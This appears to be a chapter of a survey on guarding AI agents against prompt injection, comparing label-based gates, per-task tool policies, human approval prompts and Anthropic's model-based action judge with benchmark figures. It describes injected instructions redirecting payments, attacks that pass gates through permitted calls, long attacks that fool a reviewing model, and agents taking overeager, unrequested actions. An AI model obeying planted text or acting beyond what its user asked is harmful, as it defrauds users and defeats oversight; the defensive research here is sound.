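In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's broader rule but soon added that one of the pairs it permits isn't safe, because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things can do harm without any private data. If the office agent reads strangers' emails and can post on the firm's public page, an instruction planted in an email could make it post something damaging. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it isn't sufficient against an agent's own mistakes.

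### Labels that travel with the data

Once an agent has read a private file, Schneider's automaton treats every later outside message as a leak, even if the message contains nothing from the file. A gate can be more precise if it tracks where each piece of data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that does this with two labels. One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the other records who may read it.

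Data that the agent derives from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. It is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. In symbols, ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*) for data *z* derived from *x* and *y*. For example, suppose the manager and the accountant may read the salary table, and they and a supplier may read the project plan. Only the manager and the accountant may then read a memo that draws on both documents.

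The gate then applies rules to the labels. A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if no untrusted data influenced it. A message may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in it. An owner can require both conditions or, for some tools, accept either one.

With an ordinary agent, the labels soon become too strict. Anything the model has read might influence what it writes next, so one email from a stranger makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. If the manager asks for a summary of the three latest emails as a message, FIDES works like this:

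1. The planning model requests the emails. FIDES stores the text and shows the model only a placeholder.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the stored text. FIDES stores the summary behind another placeholder.
3. The planning model sends the second placeholder to the manager, and FIDES fills in the summary.

An instruction planted in an email can reach only the second model, so it can corrupt the summary but can't add a recipient or start a payment.

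Some jobs require the planning model to use information from the text. If the job depends only on whether an email contains a meeting request, the second model can return a yes or no, which cannot carry a planted instruction. Otherwise the planning model has to read the text, and the gate then blocks consequential actions for the rest of the session.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent with no gate and never succeeded when the gate enforced the label rules. The test was easier than real use because the team labeled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a firm has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

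### The cost of strict labels

The same experiment measured how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no gate | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

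Hiding text recovered much of the lost work outside travel, but FIDES still completed only about half of the banking and messaging tasks. Some failures happened because GPT-4o confused the placeholders, and a stronger model did better. But in many of the banking failures, the gate was applying the rules correctly. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the gate blocks the payment because the file is untrusted. Paying a supplier's invoice is a task of this kind, so the rule that best protects the firm from fake invoices also stops the agent from paying genuine ones.

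Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of labels. Many real agents ask a person before every consequential action, whereas an agent whose gate uses labels has to ask only when the gate can't confirm that the action complies with the rules. The team built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model information about the rules so that it can take them into account. With the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without asking anybody. FIDES completed 50.1%, an ordinary agent with label rules 35.5%, and an ordinary agent that had to ask about every consequential action 24.3%.

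PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks a planted line in that email, the agent will treat the line as trusted. The experiment can't measure how often this would happen, because it assumed that people decide correctly whenever the agent asks.

Narrower rules can also reduce refusals. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called FORGE that records which earlier events may have influenced each action. One of its rules refuses a message to an outside recipient only if both untrusted input and sensitive data may have influenced it. Under this rule, the office agent could read the salary table and still confirm a delivery, as long as it hadn't also read a stranger's email.

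FORGE tracks influence only coarsely, because it assumes that everything in a model's conversation influences whatever the model does next. Within one long conversation, tracking influence therefore gives much the same result as tracking the order of events. It helps more when several agents work separately and only some of them have seen untrusted text.

Palumbo and colleagues also compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo. They tested both with FORGE and the benchmark's ordinary GPT-4o agent, using a prompt that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

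| Rules | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Label rules from FIDES | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Rules about each action and its arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The rules about each action and its arguments check whether the user requested the action's effect and where its target came from, so they can permit a payment even after the agent has read untrusted text. The agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under these rules as under the label rules, with almost no loss of security. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, because this agent had the label rules but didn't hide any text. Under the rules about actions and arguments, the agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did without a gate.

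### Harm that breaks no data rule

Labels record where data came from and who may see it, but many harms involve neither. Suppose the firm lets the agent make payments of up to $5,000 without approval, and the agent splits a $9,800 bill into two payments of $4,900. The manager requested the payment, the account number is correct and no private data leaves the firm, so a gate that checks only labels and the limit on each payment would permit both. An automaton that keeps a running total for each supplier could stop the second payment, but only if someone has thought to include that rule.

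Costa and colleagues describe a task in which labels made a poorly informed decision look safe. The user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions because they were untrusted, although they were the information most likely to show whether a payment was genuine. The agent therefore judged by the amounts, decided that a large transaction was suspicious and changed the password. The gate permitted the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

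Labels also miss information that the agent reveals through its choice of actions. If the agent contacts a recruiter whenever the salary table shows that somebody is underpaid, the recruiter learns something just from receiving a message. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues say that preventing it would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret, which would be as blunt as Schneider's two-state rule.

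Rules about the business itself can catch some of the harm that labels miss. Palumbo and colleagues translated the written customer-service policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into rules for FORGE, such as a rule against cancelling ineligible bookings. Averaged over three models, the share of tasks that agents completed correctly rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. The gate helped because each refusal came with a reason, which let the agent correct its mistake. But the benchmark came with hundreds of lines of written policy, and few firms have instructions that detailed for their office agents.

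## Rules written for the task at hand

A firm without detailed written policies can still base rules for its agent on the user's current request. If the manager asks the office agent to pay a $100 bill from a particular supplier, a gate can permit that payment and refuse every other use of the payment tool. This task-specific rule refuses by default, as an allowlist does, but it permits a tool only with the specified arguments, sources and order of use, and it expires when the task is done.

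### Written specifications and mimicry

Security researchers wrote specifications for ordinary programs long before AI agents existed. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* describes a project to monitor programs that run with special privileges. The researchers wrote security specifications for the programs, rather than listing known kinds of misuse, and checked the record of what each program did against its specification. Calvin Ko and colleagues set out this approach in 1997. It can detect an attack through an unknown flaw, as long as the attack makes the program do something its specification doesn't permit.

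An attacker who knows the rules can try to stay within them. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, used the term mimicry for an attack disguised as normal behavior. They studied a detector that had learned normal behavior by watching programs run, not from a written specification, and found a harmful sequence of steps it would have accepted. They tried only one attack and never ran it live, so the study shows that mimicry is possible but not how often it would work.

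Nearly all such detectors ignored the arguments of each step. Wagner and Soto suggested checking the arguments too, and keeping the description of normal behavior as small and precise as possible. Their advice also applies to agents, because the sequence "read an invoice, then make a payment" fits a fraudulent payment as well as a genuine one.

### A policy for one payment

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a gate that checks arguments in this way. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay.

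1. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and the owner's descriptions of the tools. It sees no emails, files or web pages, so planted text can't reach it.
2. This model writes a policy that names the tools the task needs and gives a rule for each argument. A rule can fix the argument to a value in the request, require a value from the output of a particular earlier step, or leave the argument free.
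3. An ordinary program replaces the model's labels for what each tool does with the owner's labels, so a mistaken model can't classify a payment as a harmless lookup.
4. The agent starts work, reads what it needs and proposes calls.
5. The gate, which contains no language model, checks each call against the policy before it runs.

The policy for this payment is short:

| Part of the call | What the policy permits |
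|---|---|
| Tool | send_money |
| Recipient | BillPay, as stated in the request |
| Amount | $100, as stated in the request |
| Number of uses | 1 |

The gate permits a call only if four conditions hold together:

right stage of the task ∧ right tool and effect ∧ every argument satisfies its rule ∧ *κ* > 0

Here *κ* is the number of permitted uses that remain. Suppose the agent proposes to send $100 to BillPay. The tool, recipient and amount all match, and *κ* = 1, so the gate reserves the one use and lets the payment run. If the agent proposes the same payment again, the gate refuses it because *κ* = 0.

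In the bad case, the agent reads a message with a planted instruction and proposes to send $100 to Mallory. The tool and amount are still correct, but the recipient isn't BillPay, so the gate blocks the payment. An allowlist that specified only the tool, send_money, would have permitted it. The gate has a record that the agent read Mallory's name, but nothing the agent reads can add a permission to the policy.

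The user's request often doesn't contain the account number. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the policy can require the recipient's account number to appear in that file. This blocks payments to an account number from a stranger's email but not to a false number in the bill itself, so the firm still needs to compare the number with its supplier records.

The argument rules provide most of ToolFence's protection. With Llama-3.3-70B, on a benchmark of planted instructions and false memories, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% without these rules. The share of user tasks completed under attack hardly changed.

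In another experiment, on banking tasks, a gate that checked only the tool's name let through 89% of unauthorized calls. A gate that also checked the source of each argument, the stage of the task and the number of uses let through 6%. The researchers had constructed many of the unauthorized calls by repeating a permitted call or moving it to the wrong stage, so the figures show that the checks work but not how common such attacks are. All the remaining errors came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, so no policy based on that request could have caught them.

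### Rules about order and earlier results

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. An allowlist written for this task has to permit listing transactions and sending money, which leaves the agent free to send any amount to anyone. Sapien, a gate developed mainly at Google, can require the agent to list the transactions first. It then lets the agent pay only someone who sent money last week, and only an amount that appears in that week's entries.

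As with ToolFence, a model that sees only the request and the tool descriptions writes the policy, and a fixed program enforces it. The policy takes the form of a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of permitted sequences. In plain words, the policy for "Pay my Acme invoice" is:

list the invoices and call the result *I*; then pay, with vendor = Acme and amount = the amount of Acme's invoice in *I*

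The order of the steps stops the agent from paying before it has seen the invoices. The fixed vendor stops it from paying anyone else, and the comparison with *I* stops it from paying an invented amount.

Sapien turns the expression into an automaton like Schneider's, but stores the results of earlier calls as well as the current state. It sometimes has to track several interpretations of the same calls. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward Acme's invoice to the accountant and answer a question from Bob, and the agent searches the mailbox twice. Either search could belong to either job, so Sapien keeps both interpretations. When the agent forwards a message, Sapien drops the interpretation in which the search for the forwarding job didn't find an Acme invoice. It refuses a call only if no remaining interpretation permits it.

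Code can't check everything a user might care about, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. A policy can instead ask a language model a yes-or-no question about the two texts. Planted text might fool the model into answering yes, but the email can still go only to the permitted address, because the model's check can only add a restriction to the policy.

### What a hijacked agent could still do

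Most tests of a gate plant instructions in an agent's data and count how often the attack succeeds. If the model ignores the instructions, the gate appears effective, as in Trajectory Labs' tests of Claude. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent and can make it issue any call the policy permits. An attack counts as blocked only if no permitted sequence of calls achieves the attacker's goal. They also assume that a language model answers every yes-or-no question the way the attacker wants.

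The researchers combined AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with its attackers' goals to make 949 attack instances. They also used Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks in applications such as GitHub and Google Workspace, and wrote the attackers' goals for it themselves. For comparison, they had a language model write an allowlist of tools for each task.

| Attacks blocked | No policy | Generated allowlist | Sapien |
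|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 0% | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The zeros follow from the assumption, since a hijacked agent with no policy can do anything. On AgentDojo, the allowlist did surprisingly well because many of the attackers' goals required a tool that the user's task didn't, but Sapien still let through less than half as many attacks as the allowlist. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, where the team deliberately chose goals that an attacker could reach with the task's own tools. This choice favors Sapien, but a sensible attacker would choose such goals too, and a fraudulent invoice also relies on tools the task needs.

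The allowlist in this comparison covers a single task. A standing allowlist would presumably have blocked fewer attacks, so writing a new list for each request seems to provide a good part of the benefit, even without rules about arguments.

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien than with no policy. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model, compared with zero to two fewer with the allowlist. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks that all four models attempted, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 with no policy.

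The allowlist did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon overall, though it permits any use of the tools it names. The model that writes an allowlist must either permit every use of a tool or forbid the tool entirely, and it often forbids risky tools. When a user asked an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list, the allowlist left out sending email, so the agent couldn't send a reply that the list called for. Sapien permitted email only after the agent had read the list, and only to the person who had sent it.

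The main drawback is the extra time. A Toolathlon task took 679 seconds on average with Sapien and 548 without a policy. AgentDojo's tasks are short, so writing the policy took up most of the time. These tasks averaged 66–144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12–62 without a policy. An extra minute hardly matters when an office agent is paying bills in the background, but somebody waiting for an answer about today's meetings would notice it.

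### Harmful content in a permitted call

Of the attacks that Sapien failed to block, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of a text. In most of them, the agent made a permitted call with harmful content. One attacker tried to make an agent compiling interview feedback change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent was supposed to write the feedback file, so the tool and the file name were both correct. This is close to mimicry, since the attack uses only steps that the task requires.

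Some of these attacks would probably fail in practice, because the count assumes that no language model ever notices harmful content. Others would succeed despite any gate on tool calls. One attacker goal, getting the agent to tell the user a certain sentence, accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo, and the agent can do that without a tool.

Another 16.1% of the misses on AgentDojo came from letting the agent read freely. Sapien often doesn't restrict which pages or files an agent may open, because the user seldom says where the information is. One attack tried only to make the agent visit a certain web page, which such a policy permits. Tighter rules about reading would stop this attack but would also break tasks in which the agent has to search for information.

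The remaining misses, 1.8% on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon, came from policies that were looser than necessary. One rule specified which scheduled payment the agent could change but not who the new recipient could be. Such an error is as hard to notice as a wrong entry on an allowlist.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further than a list of permitted sequences. A language model turns the user's request into a complete program before it sees any untrusted data, and a special interpreter runs that program. As in FIDES, each value carries labels, and a second model without tools handles untrusted text. Planted text can still lead to a false value, but it can't add a step to the program.

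A fixed program suits tasks whose steps are known at the start. Tiffany and colleagues point out that in CaMeL the policy has to perform the task itself, whereas Sapien lets the agent choose among many permitted ways to do it. Under Sapien, an agent that discovers halfway through that a file has moved can search for it if the policy permits searching.

Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max. No attack succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. ToolFence also stopped every attack, and with it the agent completed 64.3% of tasks. In a sample of 200 runs, the average time was 81.7 seconds with CaMeL, 10.3 with ToolFence and 6.3 with no defense.

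These figures come from a competitor, and the choice of model makes a large difference. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that CaMeL's original evaluation found a loss of 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. In its best-known result, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. A loss of 23 points is therefore within the original range but toward the worse end.

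### Rules from the request or from the rulebook

Progent, also from 2025, checks each tool's name and arguments against rules that a person writes in advance or a language model generates from the user's request. Yu and colleagues report that in Progent's own tests on AgentDojo, the generated rules reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completed tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Hand-written rules stopped every attack.

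Progent can also revise its rules after a tool call if a language model judges this necessary. Sapien's developers object that Progent feeds tool results to the model that writes the rules, so text planted in those results could influence the rules. They designed Sapien to add rules only from sources that the user has told the agent to follow.

NOMOS gets its rules from the owner's written policy instead of the request. A language model translates each clause into rules using a fixed set of conditions. It does this five times, and a majority vote removes unstable results. A program then checks the rules and repairs or rejects faulty ones. The finished gate decides in microseconds without a language model and applies the same rules to every task.

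Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The same 26-billion-parameter model acted as the agent and wrote Progent's rules.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, generated rules | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

With only 16 user tasks, the difference in completed tasks between Progent and NOMOS could be due to chance. The model is also fairly small, which may be why Progent did worse here than in its own tests. The attacks that succeeded against Progent are more useful to look at. All 16 involved requests that didn't state the recipient's account number, such as "pay the bill, like last month." Progent's generated rules couldn't specify the recipient, so they allowed the attacker's account number.

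NOMOS blocked these payments with a rule, applied to all requests, that the agent may pay only someone the user has named or who appears in the transaction history. The rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. In eight of 288 attack runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone already in the history, which the rule permits. ToolFence and Sapien can handle the genuine bill by tying the recipient to the file the user named, but this requires trusting the file.

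A fixed rule works badly when legitimate work depends on what the agent finds while reading. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, NOMOS's developers fixed a rule so that it checked the recipient properly. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The benchmark has no written policies, so the team wrote its own. It revised the banking policy after seeing it obstruct legitimate tasks, so the 70.8% figure somewhat overstates performance.

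A customer-service benchmark with its own written policies is a fairer test. Judged by separate, hand-written rules, 66.3% of an undefended airline agent's changes to bookings and accounts violated the policy, compared with 2.6% under NOMOS. With NOMOS, the agent made only a third as many changes but completed 47.6% of tasks instead of 39.2%. An improper cancellation usually makes the task fail anyway, so blocking one gives the agent another chance to finish correctly. In a simulated shop, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of changes. Task completion fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

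### Who writes the rules, and who checks them

At UC Davis, people could write the specifications by hand because each program had a fixed purpose. A general-purpose agent gets a new task with every request. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that manually maintained access policies soon become inadequate as plans change. A language model can write a policy in about a minute, but somebody then has to consider what happens when the model makes a mistake.

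NOMOS provides the best evidence on how often that happens. Of the 79 candidate rules the model produced from the airline's policy, 37% had a structural defect. It produced 53 from the shop's policy, and 13% of those had one. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no customer could have got past it. Another rule would have required the customer to confirm before the agent could check a flight's status.

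A program can find such defects by comparing a rule with the tool descriptions, but it can't check whether the rule does what its author intended. In a test with a telephone company's policy, the model converted a clause about checking that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a rule that forbade payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills that need them. The developers found the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

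Replaying old conversations is a good safeguard for a policy that a firm will use for months, but a policy written for a request that just arrived has no old conversations to replay. Sapien instead has the model criticize and correct its own draft, but this can't supply information the model doesn't have. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel," as the user had written it, when the booking database had "London Luxury."

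When a rule is too strict, Sapien tells the agent which condition failed so that it can try another way. This worked well on Toolathlon, where agents got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, refusals were rare, but agents failed 11 of the 20 tasks in which one occurred. The refusals mostly blocked the one action the task was about, such as changing a payment, and there was no other permitted way to do it.

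A person could also check the policy before the agent starts. The office manager could easily check the four lines that permit $100 to BillPay. But Sapien's conditions are Python functions, which few office managers can read, and its developers say it needs no human review. For payments at least, translating the policy back into a short table would let the manager catch a missing recipient.

Tiffany and colleagues allow for an attacker who has altered the agent's model, but they assume that the model writing the policy is sound. In their tests, they used the same model for both jobs. Keeping emails and web pages away from the policy writer protects it from injection, but not from a fault that both copies share. A firm worried about this could use a different developer's model to write the policies.

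### Tasks whose needs appear midway

Suppose a user tells an agent to do the tasks on a to-do list stored online. Nobody can write the full policy until the agent has read the list. Sapien's first policy permits only fetching that page and leaves a gap for the rest. Once the agent fetches the page, the policy-writing model reads the list and fills the gap with rules for those tasks. An attacker who can edit the list can add a harmful task without any injection, because the user has told the agent to follow the list. Filling the gap takes another 74 to 196 seconds on average, depending on the model.

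If the agent proposes a call that no rule covers, ToolFence can have a separate language model review it. If the model approves, the gate adds a rule allowing that tool with those exact arguments for a limited number of uses. The agent then has to propose the call again, and the gate checks it as usual.

This feature helps agents complete much more of their work. In tests with Llama-3.3-70B, agents under attack completed 44.3% of tasks when the defense included it and 35.8% when it didn't, which was worse than the 40.1% they completed with no defense. The feature raised the share of successful attacks only from 4.8% to 5.1%.

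ToolFence is much riskier when an attacker has more time. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread their instructions over several records, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max, compared with 76.3% against an undefended agent. Li and colleagues explain that such an attack can make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the job, so the reviewing model approves overly broad permissions. The initial policy is safe from planted text because its author never sees any, but the reviewer considers proposals from an agent that may have read a lot of it.

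### Requests that specify little

The request "handle my inbox" gives almost no indication of which messages to answer, forward or delete. Sapien doesn't add limits that the user hasn't stated, so its policy for such a request permits nearly any inbox action. Even "reply to Bob" can be too vague. If two people called Bob have written, the policy permits a reply to either, and one of them may be the attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask the user which Bob they meant.

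Many open-ended requests are vague only about what the agent should read. If a manager asks why sales fell in March, nobody can say in advance which files will matter, but the result should be one memo to the manager. A policy can let the agent read all the sales files and write that memo, while still blocking payments, deletions and messages to anyone else. The memo may be wrong or misleading, but the manager will read it before acting on it.

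It is harder to write rules for broad tools than for broad questions. A payment tool's arguments include the recipient and the amount, so a rule can check them, but a tool that runs Python code accepts any program as its only argument. Tiffany and colleagues removed such a tool from Toolathlon for every agent they tested, and required Sapien's policies to restrict which terminal commands an agent could run. Their results therefore provide little evidence about coding agents that work mainly through a shell. For those agents, a sandbox can limit effects that can't be predicted from a tool's arguments.

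The office manager can make some vague jobs more specific by splitting them. The agent could first be allowed only to read the inbox and list the replies and payments it proposes. The manager would then pick the ones to carry out, and each would become a request with its own narrow policy. This takes some of the manager's time every day, and the manager would still have to spot any fraudulent payment that a planted instruction put on the list.

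## Refusals, approval habits and model-based judges

Most allowlists for agents ask the user to approve unlisted actions instead of refusing them outright. They therefore depend on the user's attention, just as a manager choosing from an agent's proposed payments protects the firm only by reading the list. This approach works if users judge each request on its merits and don't avoid requests by adding entries so broad that few actions need approval. Evidence from 2026 counts against both assumptions, and Anthropic has responded by having a language model make most of the decisions.

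### What people approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts or which months either figure covers, so the rise may not be a trend.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous request and nothing else approves 99.9% of all requests. Anthropic compares the approval prompts with the plans Claude sometimes presents before starting work. Users reject 39% of those plans, so people evidently do push back when they have something readable to review. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and few people have such preferences about routine commands like listing the files in a folder.

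*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so practitioners are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

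Uninformative approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 80 of 290 incident reports involved users who had let the agent act without asking, while 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the user the least information.

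### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the language model that now judges actions in Claude Code. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the model caught 89.0%.

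Anthropic gives these totals and the number of commands that only one side caught. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rejected 6 of the 116 commands that the model allowed, or 5%. If every command had needed approval from both the model and a tester, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. So a person who clicks through prompts adds very little as a second check, at least for commands like these.

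People also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. A gate that refers more actions can therefore do less good, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous calls. One gate refers 200 calls to the user, with all ten dangerous ones spread evenly among them. At the testers' rates, the user stops 0.8 of them on average. Another gate refers 30 calls, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the user stops 1.4 on average.

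The testers weren't working on their own code, so 13.6% may be too low for a developer whose own files are at risk. "Clearly dangerous" commands are also the easiest kind for a model to recognize, and Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the study. Still, the gap of 75 percentage points could shrink a lot and still favor the model. Willison makes the more practical point that the model would still have let 11% of the commands through.

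Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got much better results from people with no software background. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the actions the job required. They saw plain descriptions instead of commands, and the session was too short to tire them.

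Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly harmless. Of the 34 people who approved everything by hand, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they welcomed the help. But 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read their private messages. Clear wording evidently helps, but it didn't make these participants reliable at screening the assistant's actions.

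### How the lists grow

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters, which has nearly the same effect. It's unclear whether those two figures are shares of all active users or only of users with rules. In the first case, about 48% of active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule, permit nearly any shell command. In the second, about 24% do.

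Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 62% figure combines two very different choices, since stopping the prompts for one harmless command gives up much less oversight than stopping them all.

These users' choice is understandable, because an interpreter rule saves them dozens of interruptions a day and they don't see its risk until something goes wrong. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. The paper recommends that developers of these tools not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

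Yan tested whether people would do better by setting rules in advance. In another group, 35 participants chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four plain categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% among people who had set no rules and reviewed every action by hand. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in the group that set rules.

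Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't confirm this, because the groups differed in several ways and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. But it does show that people who are free to write a narrow policy may mostly postpone the decision.

Some users watch the agent and interrupt it when needed instead of approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. This works well when an agent drifts off course over several minutes, but it is no use against a single command that sends out a password file.

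### A model in place of the prompt

Claude Code starts in auto mode by default on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic calls the model that reviews actions a classifier, and researchers often call such a model a judge.

An action passes through several checks, and only some actions reach the judge:

1. The program applies the user's deny rules, and any rules that say to ask, before consulting the judge (Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes this order).
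2. It permits tools on a built-in safe list, such as those for reading and searching files, along with anything that the user's allow rules cover, except for broad rules such as those for interpreters.
3. It permits edits to files inside the project folder, which developers can usually review and undo.
4. The judge decides on everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

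The judge works in two stages. In the first, it outputs only yes or no, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If the first stage results in a block, the judge examines the same material again and reasons through the decision before answering. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom necessary.

In the design Anthropic described in March, the judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. This keeps the agent from persuading the judge to make a bad decision, and it keeps instructions planted in the results from reaching the judge. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a stranger, and the agent tries to follow it. The judge doesn't see the file, but it does see the attempt to send passwords, which the user didn't ask for. A separate program scans the results and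 warns the agent about text that looks like an attempted injection.

This protection also limits what the judge can check. Suppose the office manager asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file. A judge that can't see the file can't tell whether the account number came from the bill or from a stranger's email. ToolFence and Sapien can check this. Anthropic has since given the judge selected facts, such as whether the destination for a piece of code is public, but not the full results.

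The judge also has its own lists, written in ordinary language. One names the places the firm trusts, by default only the current project's repository. Another has more than 20 block rules, covering actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging or using credentials the agent happened to find. A list of exceptions permits harmless actions that match a block rule, such as installing a package the project already declares. Finally, hard denials cover actions the judge isn't supposed to approve even when the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outsider.

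A project's own files can't add to these lists, because an attacker who supplied the project could then supply the exceptions too. Developers can add personal entries but, as Anthropic explains, can't remove the ones their employer set.

### How often the judge is wrong

In March, Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions, including harmless ones from its employees' ordinary work and overeager ones from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterward.

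| Test | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls permitted | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous calls permitted | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives but also lets a larger number of dangerous actions through. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, the judge obstructs ordinary work far less than the word lists that discarded pages about medicine and law. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it comes from nine misses among 52 actions. The true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

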